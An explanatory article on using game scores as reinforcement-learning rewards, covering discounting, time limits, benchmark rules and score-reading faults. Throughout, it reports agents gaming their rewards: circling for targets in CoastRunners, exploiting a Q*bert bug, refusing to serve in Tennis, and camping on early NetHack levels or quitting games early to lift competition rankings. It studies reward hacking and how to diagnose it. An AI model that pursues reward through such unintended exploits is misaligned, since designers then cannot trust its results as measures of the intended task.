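At a discount factor of 0.95, the finish line is so far away that its 50 points hardly count, and looping is better. At 0.99 they count enough to make finishing better. At 0.999 they count almost in full, but so do hundreds of later rewards from the loop, which together are worth more. The better choice changes from looping to finishing at about 0.973, and back to looping at about 0.9975. The usual setting of 0.99 and the 0.999 of Ape-X DQfD therefore lead to opposite behaviour in this example, although the points are the same. A longer horizon favoured the faster run in Skiing, but here it favours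 never finishing.

A larger prize at the finish line could make finishing worth more than the loop, but how large it must be depends on the discount factor. The prize would have to exceed about 110 points with a discount factor of 0.999, and about 1,010 with 0.9999. Without discounting or a time limit, no finite prize would be enough, because the loop's total grows without bound.

With an undiscounted score and a limit of $T$ steps, looping to the end earns $T/10$ points. This beats finishing at once when the limit exceeds 500 steps, or about 33 seconds at 15 decisions a second. An agent that can keep track of time can do better than either by looping until 100 steps remain and then heading for the finish line, which earns $(T - 100)/10 + 50$, or $T/10 + 40$, points. With a limit of 1,000 steps, finishing at once earns 50 points, looping earns 100, and looping before a late finish earns 140.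 With a limit of 30 minutes, the three plans earn 50, 2,700 and 2,740 points, so an agent that loops and never finishes loses only about 1.5% of its best possible score.

Finishing late makes sense only because the agent's situation changes as time runs out. With discounting and no time limit, the agent returns to the same position after every round of the loop and faces the same choice. If finishing is better after the tenth round, it was already better before the first, so an optimal agent either finishes at once or never finishes.

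A penalty for each step removes the conflict between maximising points and completing the task. If the agent loses 1 point per step and earns none, finishing in 100 steps gives a total of −100, while the total for looping keeps falling as the loop continues. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are about −63 for finishing and −100 for looping forever. Finishing is also better at every other positive discount factor because it incurs fewer penalties. Agents have fallen into loops of small rewards in several Atari games and in the boat race CoastRunners, where finishing had no such advantage.

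### When the total has no limit

If nothing ends the game, you can't rank policies by total points, because a policy that earns 1 point per step and one that earns 2 both have infinite totals. Each of the three common fixes changes the goal differently.

Discounting makes the totals finite. A constant reward of $r$ per step adds up to $r/(1-\gamma)$, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the two policies are worth 100 and 200. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective time horizon in *Return-based Scaling*. It is 100 steps for a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 steps for 0.999, or roughly 7 and 67 seconds of play. But someone has to choose the horizon, and in the loop example this choice decided whether the agent should finish.

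The *average reward* is the number of points per step in the long run:

$$\lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, E\left[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_N\,\right]$$

The long-run average reward per step gives the two policies values of 1 and 2 and requires no discount factor. But it is unaffected by anything that happens only for a limited time. A policy that scores nothing for its first 10,000 steps and then earns 1 point per step has the same average as one that earns 1 point per step from the beginning.

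If the agent maximises average reward per step, the choice between loop and finish line depends on what happens after the finish. The loop earns 0.1 points per step. If the agent gets nothing more after finishing, its long-run average falls to 0, and the loop is better. If a new episode starts immediately, an agent that keeps finishing earns 50 points every 100 steps, or 0.5 per step, which is five times the loop's rate. The usual measure in ALE is points per episode, which does not account for the time that a quick finish would free for another game.

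With a time limit, the objective is still the plain sum of points, but counting stops after a fixed number of steps. After 1,000 steps, the two policies have 1,000 and 2,000 points. These totals depend on the limit, and the best move may too, as the late finish showed. A limit can also disrupt training if the algorithm treats a time-out like a lost game and counts all later reward as zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 1 point per step, the target for the last step before a time-out is then 1, while a similar screen earlier in the episode is worth close to 100. If the screen doesn't show how much time is left, the network receives contradictory targets for similar screens. ALE has separate flags for a real ending and an outside interruption, so the algorithm can avoid this problem by adding the estimated value of the next situation after a time-out but not after a lost game.

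### Why survival pays

In an open-ended game, staying alive is valuable even though the agent gets no reward for it. Suppose an agent earns $c$ points per step on average, and after each step the game ends with probability $p$. The game then lasts $1/p$ steps on average, and the expected score is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

An agent that scores 0.1 points per step, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the game ending at each step, can expect 100 points. It can double this by scoring twice as fast or by halving the chance that the game ends. Survival matters here only because it lets the agent score more points. In Breakout, an agent rewarded only for points has no reason to keep the ball in play after reaching 864, because no more points are available.

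Discounting weakens the incentive to survive. If an agent scores $c$ points per step and has probability $p$ of dying at each step, its expected discounted return is $c/(1 - \gamma(1-p))$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $c = 0.1$, $p = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, halving the risk of death raises the return by only 5%, from about 9.1 to 9.5. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the increase is about 33%. Scoring twice as fast would double the return in both cases. An agent with a short horizon therefore learns much more readily to score faster than to live longer, even if both would improve its final score equally.

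River Raid shows how hard it can be to learn the value of survival. The player flies a plane that burns fuel, and can either shoot a fuel container for immediate points or fly over it to refuel and play longer. Human players know in advance what fuel is for, but Toromanoff's group found that general agents did not recognise it as a potential bonus and so died quickly.

The sign of the rewards also matters. Schaul and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every reward makes the return depend on how much time remains in the episode, and that this part can outweigh everything else. Adding a constant $b$ raises the undiscounted return of an episode with $T$ steps by $b \times T$. In Freeway, every game has the same length, so the constant would raise the return of every policy equally and leave their ranking unchanged. In Atlantis, a positive constant would directly reward survival.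 In the loop example, subtracting 0.2 points per step would make the loop lose 0.1 points per step, while finishing would still bring 30 points, so the agent would have a reason to finish.

Longer survival also gives an agent more to learn from. Machado and colleagues note that in many games, episodes last longer when an agent plays better. The first ALE studies trained agents for a fixed number of episodes, so an agent that became good early received more experience than a slower learner, which could exaggerate the difference. Researchers have since mostly measured training in frames.

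### SABER and the time limit

In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a racing game, agents never died and their scores grew roughly in proportion to the time allowed. When Toromanoff's group proposed SABER (Standardized Atari BEnchmark for Reinforcement learning) in 2019, most recent papers allowed 30 minutes of play per episode, but Machado's group had used 5. The same agent could therefore score about six times as many points under the longer limit.

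The 30-minute limit also hid differences between agents. In Atlantis and Video Pinball, three well-known agents had almost identical published scores because all of them were still playing when time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to minor variations. They also argue that the highest published Atlantis score, 2,311,815 points for the learning method PPO, is almost certainly an error because no agent could score that much in 30 minutes. C51's developers had made the same kind of mistake with their agent and later corrected it.

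Toromanoff's group measured the effect by evaluating Rainbow and their own Rainbow-IQN under three limits, after 200 million frames of training. On their scale, 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record.

| Agent | Measure | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Median | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
| Rainbow | Mean | 14.86% | 17.09% | 24.54% |
| Rainbow | Games above the record | 0 | 1 | 3 |
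| Rainbow-IQN | Median | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |
| Rainbow-IQN | Mean | 17.62% | 20.18% | 30.89% |
| Rainbow-IQN | Games above the record | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The median hardly changes, because in a typical game the agents were far from the record however long they were allowed to play. The mean rises much more, and a few games account for much of the increase. Rainbow-IQN was still gaining points after 100 hours in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids. In Asteroids, this happened in all five of its training runs but in none of Rainbow's five.

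Toromanoff and colleagues recorded such results as infinite and counted each as 200% of the world record in the mean. Rainbow-IQN's three such results contribute about 10.3 percentage points to its mean of 30.89% over 58 games, or a third of the total. A cap of 1,000% would have raised its mean to about 72% with the same game scores.

SABER lets an episode run as long as the agent keeps scoring and stops it after 5 minutes without any reward. In practice, the group also capped episodes at 100 hours. They wanted no limit, partly because human players had needed several hours to set many of the records. But the emulator sometimes got stuck, and a single stuck episode could ruin an agent's training. In Battle Zone, the emulator got stuck consistently, and even 20 hours of random actions neither brought a reward nor ended the game.

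The 5-minute rule works for a stuck emulator, and it would also stop an agent that had reached the maximum score in Breakout. It doesn't stop an agent that keeps scoring a few points in a loop, because each score restarts the count. Long episodes also use up many training frames. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames, more than a tenth of the 200 million on which the agents trained.

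Later agents have come closer to the human records, although their figures were produced under different rules. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) compiles human records for all 57 games in the usual set and reports a mean of 125.92% of the record for Agent57 and 154.27% for GDI-H³, which Fan helped develop. These means are uncapped, so one score far above the record can offset many below it, and they do not show that either agent beats the record in most games. The choice of human reference can also reverse a ranking. MuZero has a much higher median than GDI-H³ when scores are compared with those of average human players, but a lower one when they are compared with the records.

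Fan also objects that final scores leave out how long an agent trained. By Fan's calculation, the 100 billion frames used to train Agent57 correspond to 52.7 years of play, longer than Atari games had existed. Fan recommends limiting training to 200 million frames, or about 38.5 days of play. SABER's rule instead concerns how long an agent may play during evaluation.

### NetHack has both a score and an ending

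NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game drawn in text characters, has both a score and a final goal, so points and completion can be compared directly. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) describes winning as going down through dozens of levels to the bottom of the dungeon, fetching the Amulet of Yendor, returning to the starting level and escaping. Players call this *ascending*. The score rises along the way, and a player whose character dies has to start again in a newly generated dungeon.

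In 2021, participants in a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS tried to build a program that could win the game NetHack. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that the competition ran for 144 days and drew 631 submissions. The organisers ranked programs first by the number of games won, then by median score and then by mean score. No program came near winning, so in practice the median score decided the ranking.

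High scores generally go with good play in NetHack, but not always. In a sample of 20,000 winning games by human players, the average score was 6.98 million, yet a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can. The best program in the competition had a median score of 5,300. With the Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, it scored more than 30,000 points in about one game in 20. Those scores were over twice the minimum for a win, but the program was nowhere near winning, which requires a quest, special items and about 50 dungeon levels.

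Several entries deliberately kept their characters on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are less dangerous. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, likewise describes high-scoring NetHack agents that camped on early levels and killed monsters instead of trying to ascend. The strategy protected weak characters and so raised the median score, but it made winning impossible because the Amulet lies at the bottom. Hambro and colleagues think it also contributed to the many deaths from starvation, since a character that doesn't explore soon runs out of food.

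Some programs also ended their games early once they had reached a certain score. The organisers had set a fixed period for running thousands of games, so a very long game used up time that the others needed. Raising a game already above the median from 20,000 to 200,000 points also left the median unchanged. In effect, the ranking rewarded reaching a good enough score in each game, although the teams were competing for the highest median. In the two entries with the clearest signs of early stopping, 44% and 46% of games ended by quitting.

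The three best programs overall followed rules that their developers had written by hand. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* reports that the best of them, AutoAscend, still outperformed all other NetHack agents at the end of 2023. The two entries that Hambro and colleagues single out for staying on the first level both used neural networks. But one of the two entries that showed clear signs of stopping early was a hand-written program, so playing for the ranking was not unique to reinforcement learning. Hambro and colleagues conclude that many teams pursued points at the expense of getting deeper into the dungeon, and suggest that a future competition could count achievements along the way instead.

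### How BALROG measures progress

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models and vision-language models, takes a similar approach. It combines six game environments, including NetHack, and rates the model's performance in each from 0 to 100. In three of them, an episode counts as 100 if the model completes the task, such as pushing four boulders onto four marked spots, and 0 otherwise. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the rating is the share of 22 achievements the model reaches, such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe and finding a diamond.

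Paglieri's group rejected NetHack's own score because it doesn't adequately reflect how far a player has got. They replaced it with a scale of progress through the game based on data. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.5% on this scale. These 2024 results are weak evidence about current models, but the benchmark is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes it as a case study in which readers build their own agents.

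Counting achievements removes the reward for repeating the same action. A model that collects wood a hundred times in Crafter gets the same credit as one that collects it once, and after 22 achievements it has nothing more to gain. GPT-4o scored highest in the tests with text descriptions, at 33.1%, or about seven achievements. However, the designers have to choose which achievements to count, while a game score comes with the game.

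Rating only completion is the strictest alternative, but it does not distinguish between failed attempts. No model solved the boulder puzzles, so every model received 0, even if it had moved three boulders into place. Counting ascensions had the same weakness in the NetHack competition. All the entries tied on that measure, so they were ranked by score.

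## What do agents do when earning points and playing as intended part ways?

When earning points has conflicted with playing as intended, agents have usually taken whatever points were easiest to get. They have collected one bonus over and over, punched monkeys instead of climbing, avoided serving in tennis, shot their own fuel supplies and triggered a bug worth nearly a million points. Some of these behaviours earned more than proper play would have, so they may be successes at the wrong task. Others earned much less and therefore failed even to maximise points.

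### The same bonus in Bank Heist

In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through a series of mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. When Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN with clipped rewards, the agent learned that bonuses reappear after the level changes. It took the same bonus repeatedly until the game timed out, and never reached a good score. The researchers saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. In each case, the agent found the loop quickly and spent the rest of its training on it.

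Such a loop is hard to leave because the agent learns from its own play. Once it mostly repeats the loop, it gets little experience of other routes, so its estimates of their value stay low. To find something better, it would have to give up a reliable reward for a long series of moves that earn nothing at first. Toromanoff's group considers the usual sources of variety, such as random moves or noise in the network's weights, far from sufficient for most Atari games.

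Clipping and discounting may also have kept the agent in the loop. Suppose the loop brings a bonus every 50 steps, while a better plan brings nothing for 300 steps and then a reward every 20 steps. Each reward counts as 1 after clipping. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth about 1.5 and the better plan about 0.2, so an agent could explore the whole game and still prefer the loop. In a long game, however, the better plan brings more than twice as many rewards.

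### Punching monkeys in Kangaroo

Kangaroo has led to the most follow-up work. The player is a mother kangaroo who climbs ladders to the top floor, where monkeys hold her joey captive. She earns points by punching other monkeys that attack her and throw coconuts. Toromanoff's group reported that their agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next one. They attributed this to weak exploration and suspected that reward clipping made it worse, because a large reward for changing level would have counted no more than any other.

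Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt have studied Kangaroo with *object-centric* agents, which receive a list of the objects on the screen and their positions instead of the image. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2023) presents the software they built for this, which can read the list from the console's memory. Their explanation of what happens in the game differs from Toromanoff's. According to *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024), punching monkeys brings a higher total reward than climbing up to save the joey. If so, an agent that stays at the bottom has learned what its reward favors, and the fault lies in the reward.

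They trained object-centric agents called SCoBots, and ordinary PPO agents that learn from pixels, for 20 million frames. Neither kind of agent completed the level, and reward clipping can't explain this because the rewards were unclipped. They then trained "guided" SCoBots with an extra reward for moving towards the joey, given for going up and for going left or right depending on the floor. These agents completed the level every time.

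The group's own scores fit poorly with its explanation:

| Player | Average score in Kangaroo | Completes the level? |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 52 | – |
| PPO | 790 | No |
| SCoBots without guidance | 2,777 | No |
| Human reference | 3,035 | – |
| SCoBots with guidance | 4,050 | Yes |

The guided agents scored 46% more than the unguided ones, though they should have scored less if punching earned more points than rescuing. The comparison is imperfect because the guided agents also had fewer inputs and fewer possible actions, and the unguided agents' scores varied widely. The group also trained PPO on an older version of the environment, with clipped rewards and no sticky actions, where it averaged 13,297 points. None of the agents in the table came close to that, so we can't tell from their scores which way of playing earns the most points in the end.

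A second experiment from Darmstadt supports the exploration account. *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) gave an agent some knowledge of ladders. The language model GPT-4o wrote rules such as "go right if the ladder is to your right on the same floor" and "go up if you are on a ladder", and training adjusted the weight of each rule. A neural network took over when a monkey or a coconut came close. GPT-4o's prompt did not mention that the kangaroo can punch, so the network had to learn that. The combined agent scored 12,619 points, compared with 790 for PPO, which had apparently missed a much better way of scoring.

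That better way of playing may still have been mostly punching. When Shindo and colleagues removed the enemies from Kangaroo, the PPO agent scored nothing and their own agent averaged only 187 points. They also tested a version with the ladders in new places, so the missing monkeys may not explain the whole drop. But the result raises the possibility that the ladder rules helped mainly by taking the agent to places where it could punch more monkeys.

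The question remains open in more recent work. *GRAIL* (2026) describes an agent that learned a distorted idea of what it means to be on a ladder, and suggests that a likely cause is "the disproportionately high reward for reaching the top". If that reward is the plain game score, climbing earns many points, and agents that stay at the bottom miss them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that object-centric agents cope better with changed graphics but still rely on shortcuts when a game's rules change, so giving agents a list of objects does not solve the problem by itself.

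The version of Kangaroo in JAXtari would allow a more direct test. Delfosse and colleagues gave it optional rules that remove the monkeys or the fruit, keep the game on the first level, or give a negative reward for punching. With the punching penalty, an agent that knew how to reach the joey but had preferred punching monkeys should start climbing, while one that had never learned to climb would stop scoring until it discovered the ladders.

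### Refusing to serve in Tennis

In Tennis, the reward is 1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost. An agent with probability $p$ of winning a point can therefore expect

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

from playing it, which is negative unless the agent wins more than half its points. If the agent never serves, no point begins and its reward stays at zero. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents learn to do just that. Pitfall, a jungle game in which random moves also lose far more than they gain, has the same effect.

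Random play averages −23.8 in Tennis. A player who loses a set without winning a point scores −24, so a random agent wins fewer than one point in a hundred. Even if practice raised that to 30%, the agent would still expect to lose 0.4 per point, so it would do better by not serving. It would have to keep losing for a long time before tennis became worth playing, but it stops practising as soon as it discovers that not serving avoids the losses.

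Not serving is thus the best policy among those a beginner can carry out, but far from the best policy in the game. The usual human reference makes it look better than it is. The reference player scored −8.3, so an agent that scores zero has a human-normalised score of

$$\frac{0 - (-23.8)}{-8.3 - (-23.8)} \approx 1.54$$

or 154%. It counts as better than human without having hit a ball.

The guided SCoBots averaged 0.0 in Tennis with a spread of 0.0, which is what agents that never start a point would score. Delfosse and colleagues don't explain this result. Their unguided agents averaged 2.4, so they must have played at least some of the time.

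### Shooting the fuel in River Raid

Agents in River Raid die early because they shoot fuel containers instead of collecting them, which Toromanoff's group attributes to a lack of basic knowledge. Human players also know without being told to climb ladders and avoid skulls, even when neither changes the score.

A short horizon can make an agent undervalue fuel. Suppose the agent has enough fuel for another 300 steps, or 20 seconds, and normally earns one clipped reward every 15 steps. It reaches a fuel container and can either shoot it for a reward of 1 or refuel and play for 300 steps longer. Refuelling brings 20 extra rewards, but the first is more than 300 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 20 rewards are worth only about 0.3 in total, so shooting is better. With a factor of 0.999, they are worth about 12.7, so refuelling is better.

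This doesn't fully explain the early deaths. As the tank empties, the extra rewards from refuelling get closer in time, and in this example refuelling becomes the better choice even at 0.99 once fewer than about 175 steps of fuel remain. An agent that had learned what fuel does would therefore waste containers while its tank was full and refuel when it was nearly empty. Agents that run out of fuel have probably not learned that refuelling makes the game last longer.

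Oxygen has the same role in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and rescues divers, and has to surface before the air runs out. Shindo and colleagues found that PPO agents concentrated on the sharks and never refilled their oxygen. They explain that the game penalises surfacing without a rescued diver, so the agents' early attempts to surface would mostly have been penalised. Surfacing is worth learning only if the agent also collects divers, which these agents had not learned to do. The agent with rules for both had more than six times PPO's human-normalised score.

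### Two exploits in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colour, and completes a level by changing them all. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play Q\*bert and seven other games with an *evolution strategy*, a method that needs no estimates of future reward. In each round, the algorithm makes 798 copies of a network, with small random changes to each copy's weights. Each copy plays one game. The algorithm then averages the 50 highest-scoring copies, counting the better ones more heavily, to produce the network for the next round.

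This training objective is much closer to the game score than DQN's. The algorithm ranks whole games by their raw score, without clipping or discounting. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each game continue after the loss of a life, up to a limit of 25,000 steps, so that the networks could learn strategies that span several lives.

One network learned to gather some points at the start and then stop trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died too. The network lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn an extra one, so it could keep repeating the cycle. DQN's training would have discouraged this because it ended the episode at each lost life.

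Another network found a bug. After completing the first level, it hopped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the cubes began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million points before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why. The exploit was unreliable, since the same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in how they began.

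Three networks, each trained for five hours, averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points over 30 test games. The score table doesn't show which network used which exploit, but the highest average has a standard deviation of 433,050, which suggests that network used the bug. Eight games at about 981,000 points and 22 at about 2,000 would produce almost exactly this average and spread. The score of the jumping strategy remains unclear.

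The networks showed the same tendency in milder form in other games. In Alien, one picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appear, to collect points for each new one. It could not detect when the invincibility ended. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the unclipped rewards, which led the networks to pursue high-scoring targets, sometimes "at the cost of the main game objective".

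### The boat that never finished

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat race. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress through the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on the game score. The agent settled in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a wide circle and knocked over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

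Unlike the agent in Bank Heist, the boat found a loop that earned more points than anyone could by completing the course normally.

Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners as an Atari game in ALE. OpenAI's post doesn't mention Atari or ALE. It names Universe, OpenAI's software for training agents, and its screenshot shows a game in a web page. CoastRunners is therefore evidence about using game scores as rewards, but it is not an Atari result.

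The loop depended on the course's layout as much as on the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues point out that rewarding items along a path is a reasonable way to encourage progress until the items reappear. They doubt that the agent would have learned to go in circles if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the course had lacked a lagoon.

### Three diagnoses

These cases have at least three causes, and comparing the agent's score with what good, ordinary play would earn helps distinguish them. If the agent scored more, the score may not reflect the intended task. If it scored less, proper play would still earn more points, but the agent failed to find it, usually because it explored too little. Separately, the environment may have a fault that awards points its rules were never meant to give.

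| Case | Score compared with good ordinary play | Most likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist and similar loops | Lower | Too little exploration, perhaps made worse by clipping and discounting |
| Kangaroo, staying at the bottom | Lower than that of agents that climb | Too little exploration, though the Darmstadt group blames the score |
| Tennis, not serving | Lower, but higher than a beginner's | Too little exploration |
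| River Raid and Seaquest, running out of fuel or air | Lower | Too little exploration, with a short horizon as a possible further cause in River Raid |
| Q\*bert, jumping off with the enemy | Unclear | The score misstates the task, if the loop beats clearing levels |
| Q\*bert, blinking cubes | Probably far higher | A fault in the environment |
| CoastRunners | Higher | The score misstates the task |

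More exploration alone would not fix some of the failures attributed to too little exploration. Clipping and discounting can make poor play the best policy under the training objective, as clipping probably did when agents avoided strikes in Bowling. In such cases the problem comes from altering the game score rather than from the score itself. Retraining the same agent on raw rewards with a longer horizon would help show whether a failure comes from too little exploration or from the altered score.

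The diagnosis matters because the two problems need different remedies. A better learner should escape from the loop in Bank Heist, but in CoastRunners it would only get better at circling. Consistent with the Bank Heist prediction, Agent57, with its exploration bonuses and longer horizons, later passed the human reference in Bank Heist, Kangaroo, Krull, Tutankham, River Raid and Seaquest. Those scores don't prove that it played the games as intended, and in Tennis even an agent that never serves would pass the human reference.

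Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend, so the term fits CoastRunners and the Q\*bert bug much better than Bank Heist or Tennis. Dharna and colleagues divide it into cases where the reward is flawed and needs replacing, and cases where the environment has too few constraints and the program needs repair. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy. In their own CoastRunners example, one could stop the boat's circling either by rewarding progress instead of targets or by preventing the targets from coming back.

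A flaw in the score can also go unnoticed if the agent is too weak to exploit it. The best of the three Q\*bert networks averaged 8,000 points after one hour of training, and only one reached a six-figure average after five hours. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues had stopped early or trained only one network, the game might have looked like a sound test.

### Is a high-scoring exploit good play?

One can object that the goal of an arcade game is to score points. Arcade players compete for high scores, and the human records that Toromanoff's group collected are mostly point totals. The CoastRunners agent was rewarded only for its score, not for finishing the race, and it outscored people. Calling the result a failure therefore adds a rule that was in neither the game's scoring nor the agent's reward.

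Chrabaszcz and colleagues list among their paper's contributions that the algorithm found new solutions that exploit a game's design, and even bugs, to reach unprecedented scores. They also describe a network that made a hole at one side of the wall in Breakout and sent the ball through it to score quickly. Few people would call that cheating, although it also earns many points for little work. The trick still clears the wall, so the agent is doing the game's task as it earns points.

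The objection that the score is the point applies only where an exploit earns more points than ordinary play. The agents in Bank Heist, Tennis and River Raid missed points they could have had, so they played badly even by that standard.

Researchers sometimes rely on a game's score to stand for another goal. OpenAI said it had assumed that the score in CoastRunners reflected the informal goal of finishing the race, and it had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. That benchmark would have rated OpenAI's agent above human players, although its boat never finished the course. One can accept that the agent played CoastRunners excellently and still reject its score as a measure of racing.

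Game descriptions often don't specify which goal comes first. *OCAtari* describes the goal of Kangaroo as scoring as many points as possible while rescuing the baby. People can cite the points to defend the monkey-punching agent or the rescue to criticize it. The description doesn't cover a conflict between the two goals, probably because a human player would be expected to pursue both.

The Q\*bert bug is harder to defend as good play, since the points come from a malfunction. An agent that learns only from rewards cannot tell a malfunction from a rule, because points from either raise the score in the same way. People who know how the game is supposed to run have to make that distinction. A score of nearly a million is a genuine result for a researcher who wants to know which algorithm collects the most points, but as evidence of how well the network plays Q\*bert, it shows little more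 than that the network cleared the first level.

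## What makes a game score a sound reward signal?

A score works as a reward only if the software measures it correctly, it ranks behaviour as the designer intends, and it changes often enough for an agent to learn from it. The goal must also be one that a single number can express. ALE measures most scores correctly, apart from faults at the upper limit of some games' counters. Scores vary from game to game in how well they rank play and how easily an agent can learn from them. A single number can express a great many goals, but it cannot express some very simple ones.

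### How ALE reads the score

ALE reads the score from the console's memory, which Bellemare and colleagues give as 128 bytes. Games store their scores in different bytes, so ALE needs separate code for each game. Many games store two decimal digits in a byte, so three bytes can hold a score of up to 999,999. After each frame, the code assembles the digits, subtracts the previous score and returns the difference as the reward. It reads the number of lives and whether the game has ended from other bytes.

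Someone has to find these addresses. The Farama Foundation, the non-profit that maintains ALE, also maintains Stable-Retro, a similar tool for other consoles. Its *Game Integration* explains how to add a game to Stable-Retro. The user supplies a starting state, a reward function, a condition for the end of the game, and a file that lists the game's variables by memory address. If the score's address were wrong, the agent would train on an unrelated number, and the learning algorithm could not detect the error.

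The Farama Foundation generally refers readers to each Atari game's manual for the exact rewards. But a manual describes the points a player should get, while the agent's reward depends on the values stored in the game's memory.

### When the counter starts again from zero

In Asterix, the player collects objects for points and loses a life by touching a lyre. Suppose the score is 999,900 and the agent collects objects worth 200 points. The new score should be 1,000,100, but the counter has only six digits and shows 100. ALE then calculates the reward as

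$$100 - 999{,}900 = -999{,}800$$

so the agent receives an enormous penalty for a good move.

Toromanoff and colleagues found this fault in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender. Once their first version of Rainbow reached a million points in Asterix, it was playing almost perfectly and passed the million mark many times before dying, but its recorded scores collapsed to seemingly random values below a million. They noticed the same pattern in the published Asterix scores of Rainbow and Ape-X, another DQN descendant. An agent that earns 3,200,000 points gets credit for only 200,000, so it ranks below one that earns 900,000.

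During training, reward clipping turns a reward of −999,800 into −1, a penalty too small to matter much beside the thousands of positive rewards the agent collects on the way to a million. The fault therefore shows up only in evaluation, where researchers use the raw score.

The counter's rollover at a million points does more harm to an agent that learns from raw rewards. Its undiscounted return is whatever the counter shows at the end, so its best plan, even in an open-ended game, is to stop just short of a million points and avoid scoring again. Discounting doesn't remove the problem, since at a discount factor of 0.999 a penalty of 999,800 points one minute ahead still counts for about 410,000.

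Toromanoff's group recommends ignoring very large negative rewards, saying that no genuine reward in their 61 games is below −1,000. Skiing seems to be an exception. The Agent57 paper reports that the game gives its whole reward at the end of the run. If so, even the human record of −3,272 is below that limit, and the rule would discard the only reward in the game.

Adding back the counter's range is safer, since −999,800 + 1,000,000 = 200. ALE does this for Space Invaders, which has a four-digit counter and never takes points away. Its code treats any drop in the score as a rollover and adds 10,000. Agent57 averaged more than 48,000 points on the game, which would have been impossible without the correction.

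### Reading the score with a camera

A robot that plays on a real console can't look up the score in memory. In 2025, the game programmer John Carmack presented such a robot, built by his company, Keen Technologies. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), the page for the recorded talk, describes it as an attempt to ground reinforcement learning in physical reality. A camera filmed the screen of an Atari 2600+, a modern remake of the console, while motors moved a joystick and a laptop ran the learning agent.

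According to Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, reading the score reliably was, surprisingly, the trickiest part of the project. The team had several score readers but still worried that the readers would fail in public. The slides, *Research Directions*, add that the method used game-dependent heuristics. The team dropped Yars' Revenge because it hides the score most of the time, and Berzerk because it moves the score around and also displays other things. They kept Q\*bert, although its score disappears when the player is at the top of the pyramid.

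A misread digit would create false rewards. If the camera reads 1,480 as 7,480 and then reads the next frame correctly, the agent receives 6,000 points and loses them a moment later. The two errors cancel in the undiscounted return, but the agent may still learn to repeat whatever it was doing when the false reward arrived.

The team's later design avoids reading digits. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) replaced the console with a small computer that runs ALE and shows the game on a five-inch screen. Next to the game, it displays AprilTags, square black-and-white markers that software can easily identify in a camera image. One marker shows whether the reward is 0, 1 or −1. A second changes each time the agent gets a nonzero reward, so that two rewards in quick succession don't look like one.

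The robot learned on all six games the team tried, including Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Kangaroo. Each run lasted five and a half hours, and all the runs together took about 145 hours without anyone having to intervene.

The markers can't distinguish a pellet from a ghost worth 1,600 points. Javed and colleagues report average reward per step, so their results measure how often the agent scored but not how many points it made. The robot still depends on ALE to read the score from memory, so if the counter in Asterix rolled over, the camera would correctly read a marker for −1 even though the agent had gained points.

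### Does the score rank behaviour as intended?

A correctly measured score can still favour the wrong behaviour. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave this problem its first formal definition. They compare two reward functions, such as a game's score and a perfect measure of the intended task. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under the two rewards. The pair is *hackable* if the agent has two policies available, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

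$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The game score and the reward for the intended task are an *unhackable* pair if no change from one policy to another improves the return under one and worsens it under the other. Improving the score can then never make the agent worse at the intended task.

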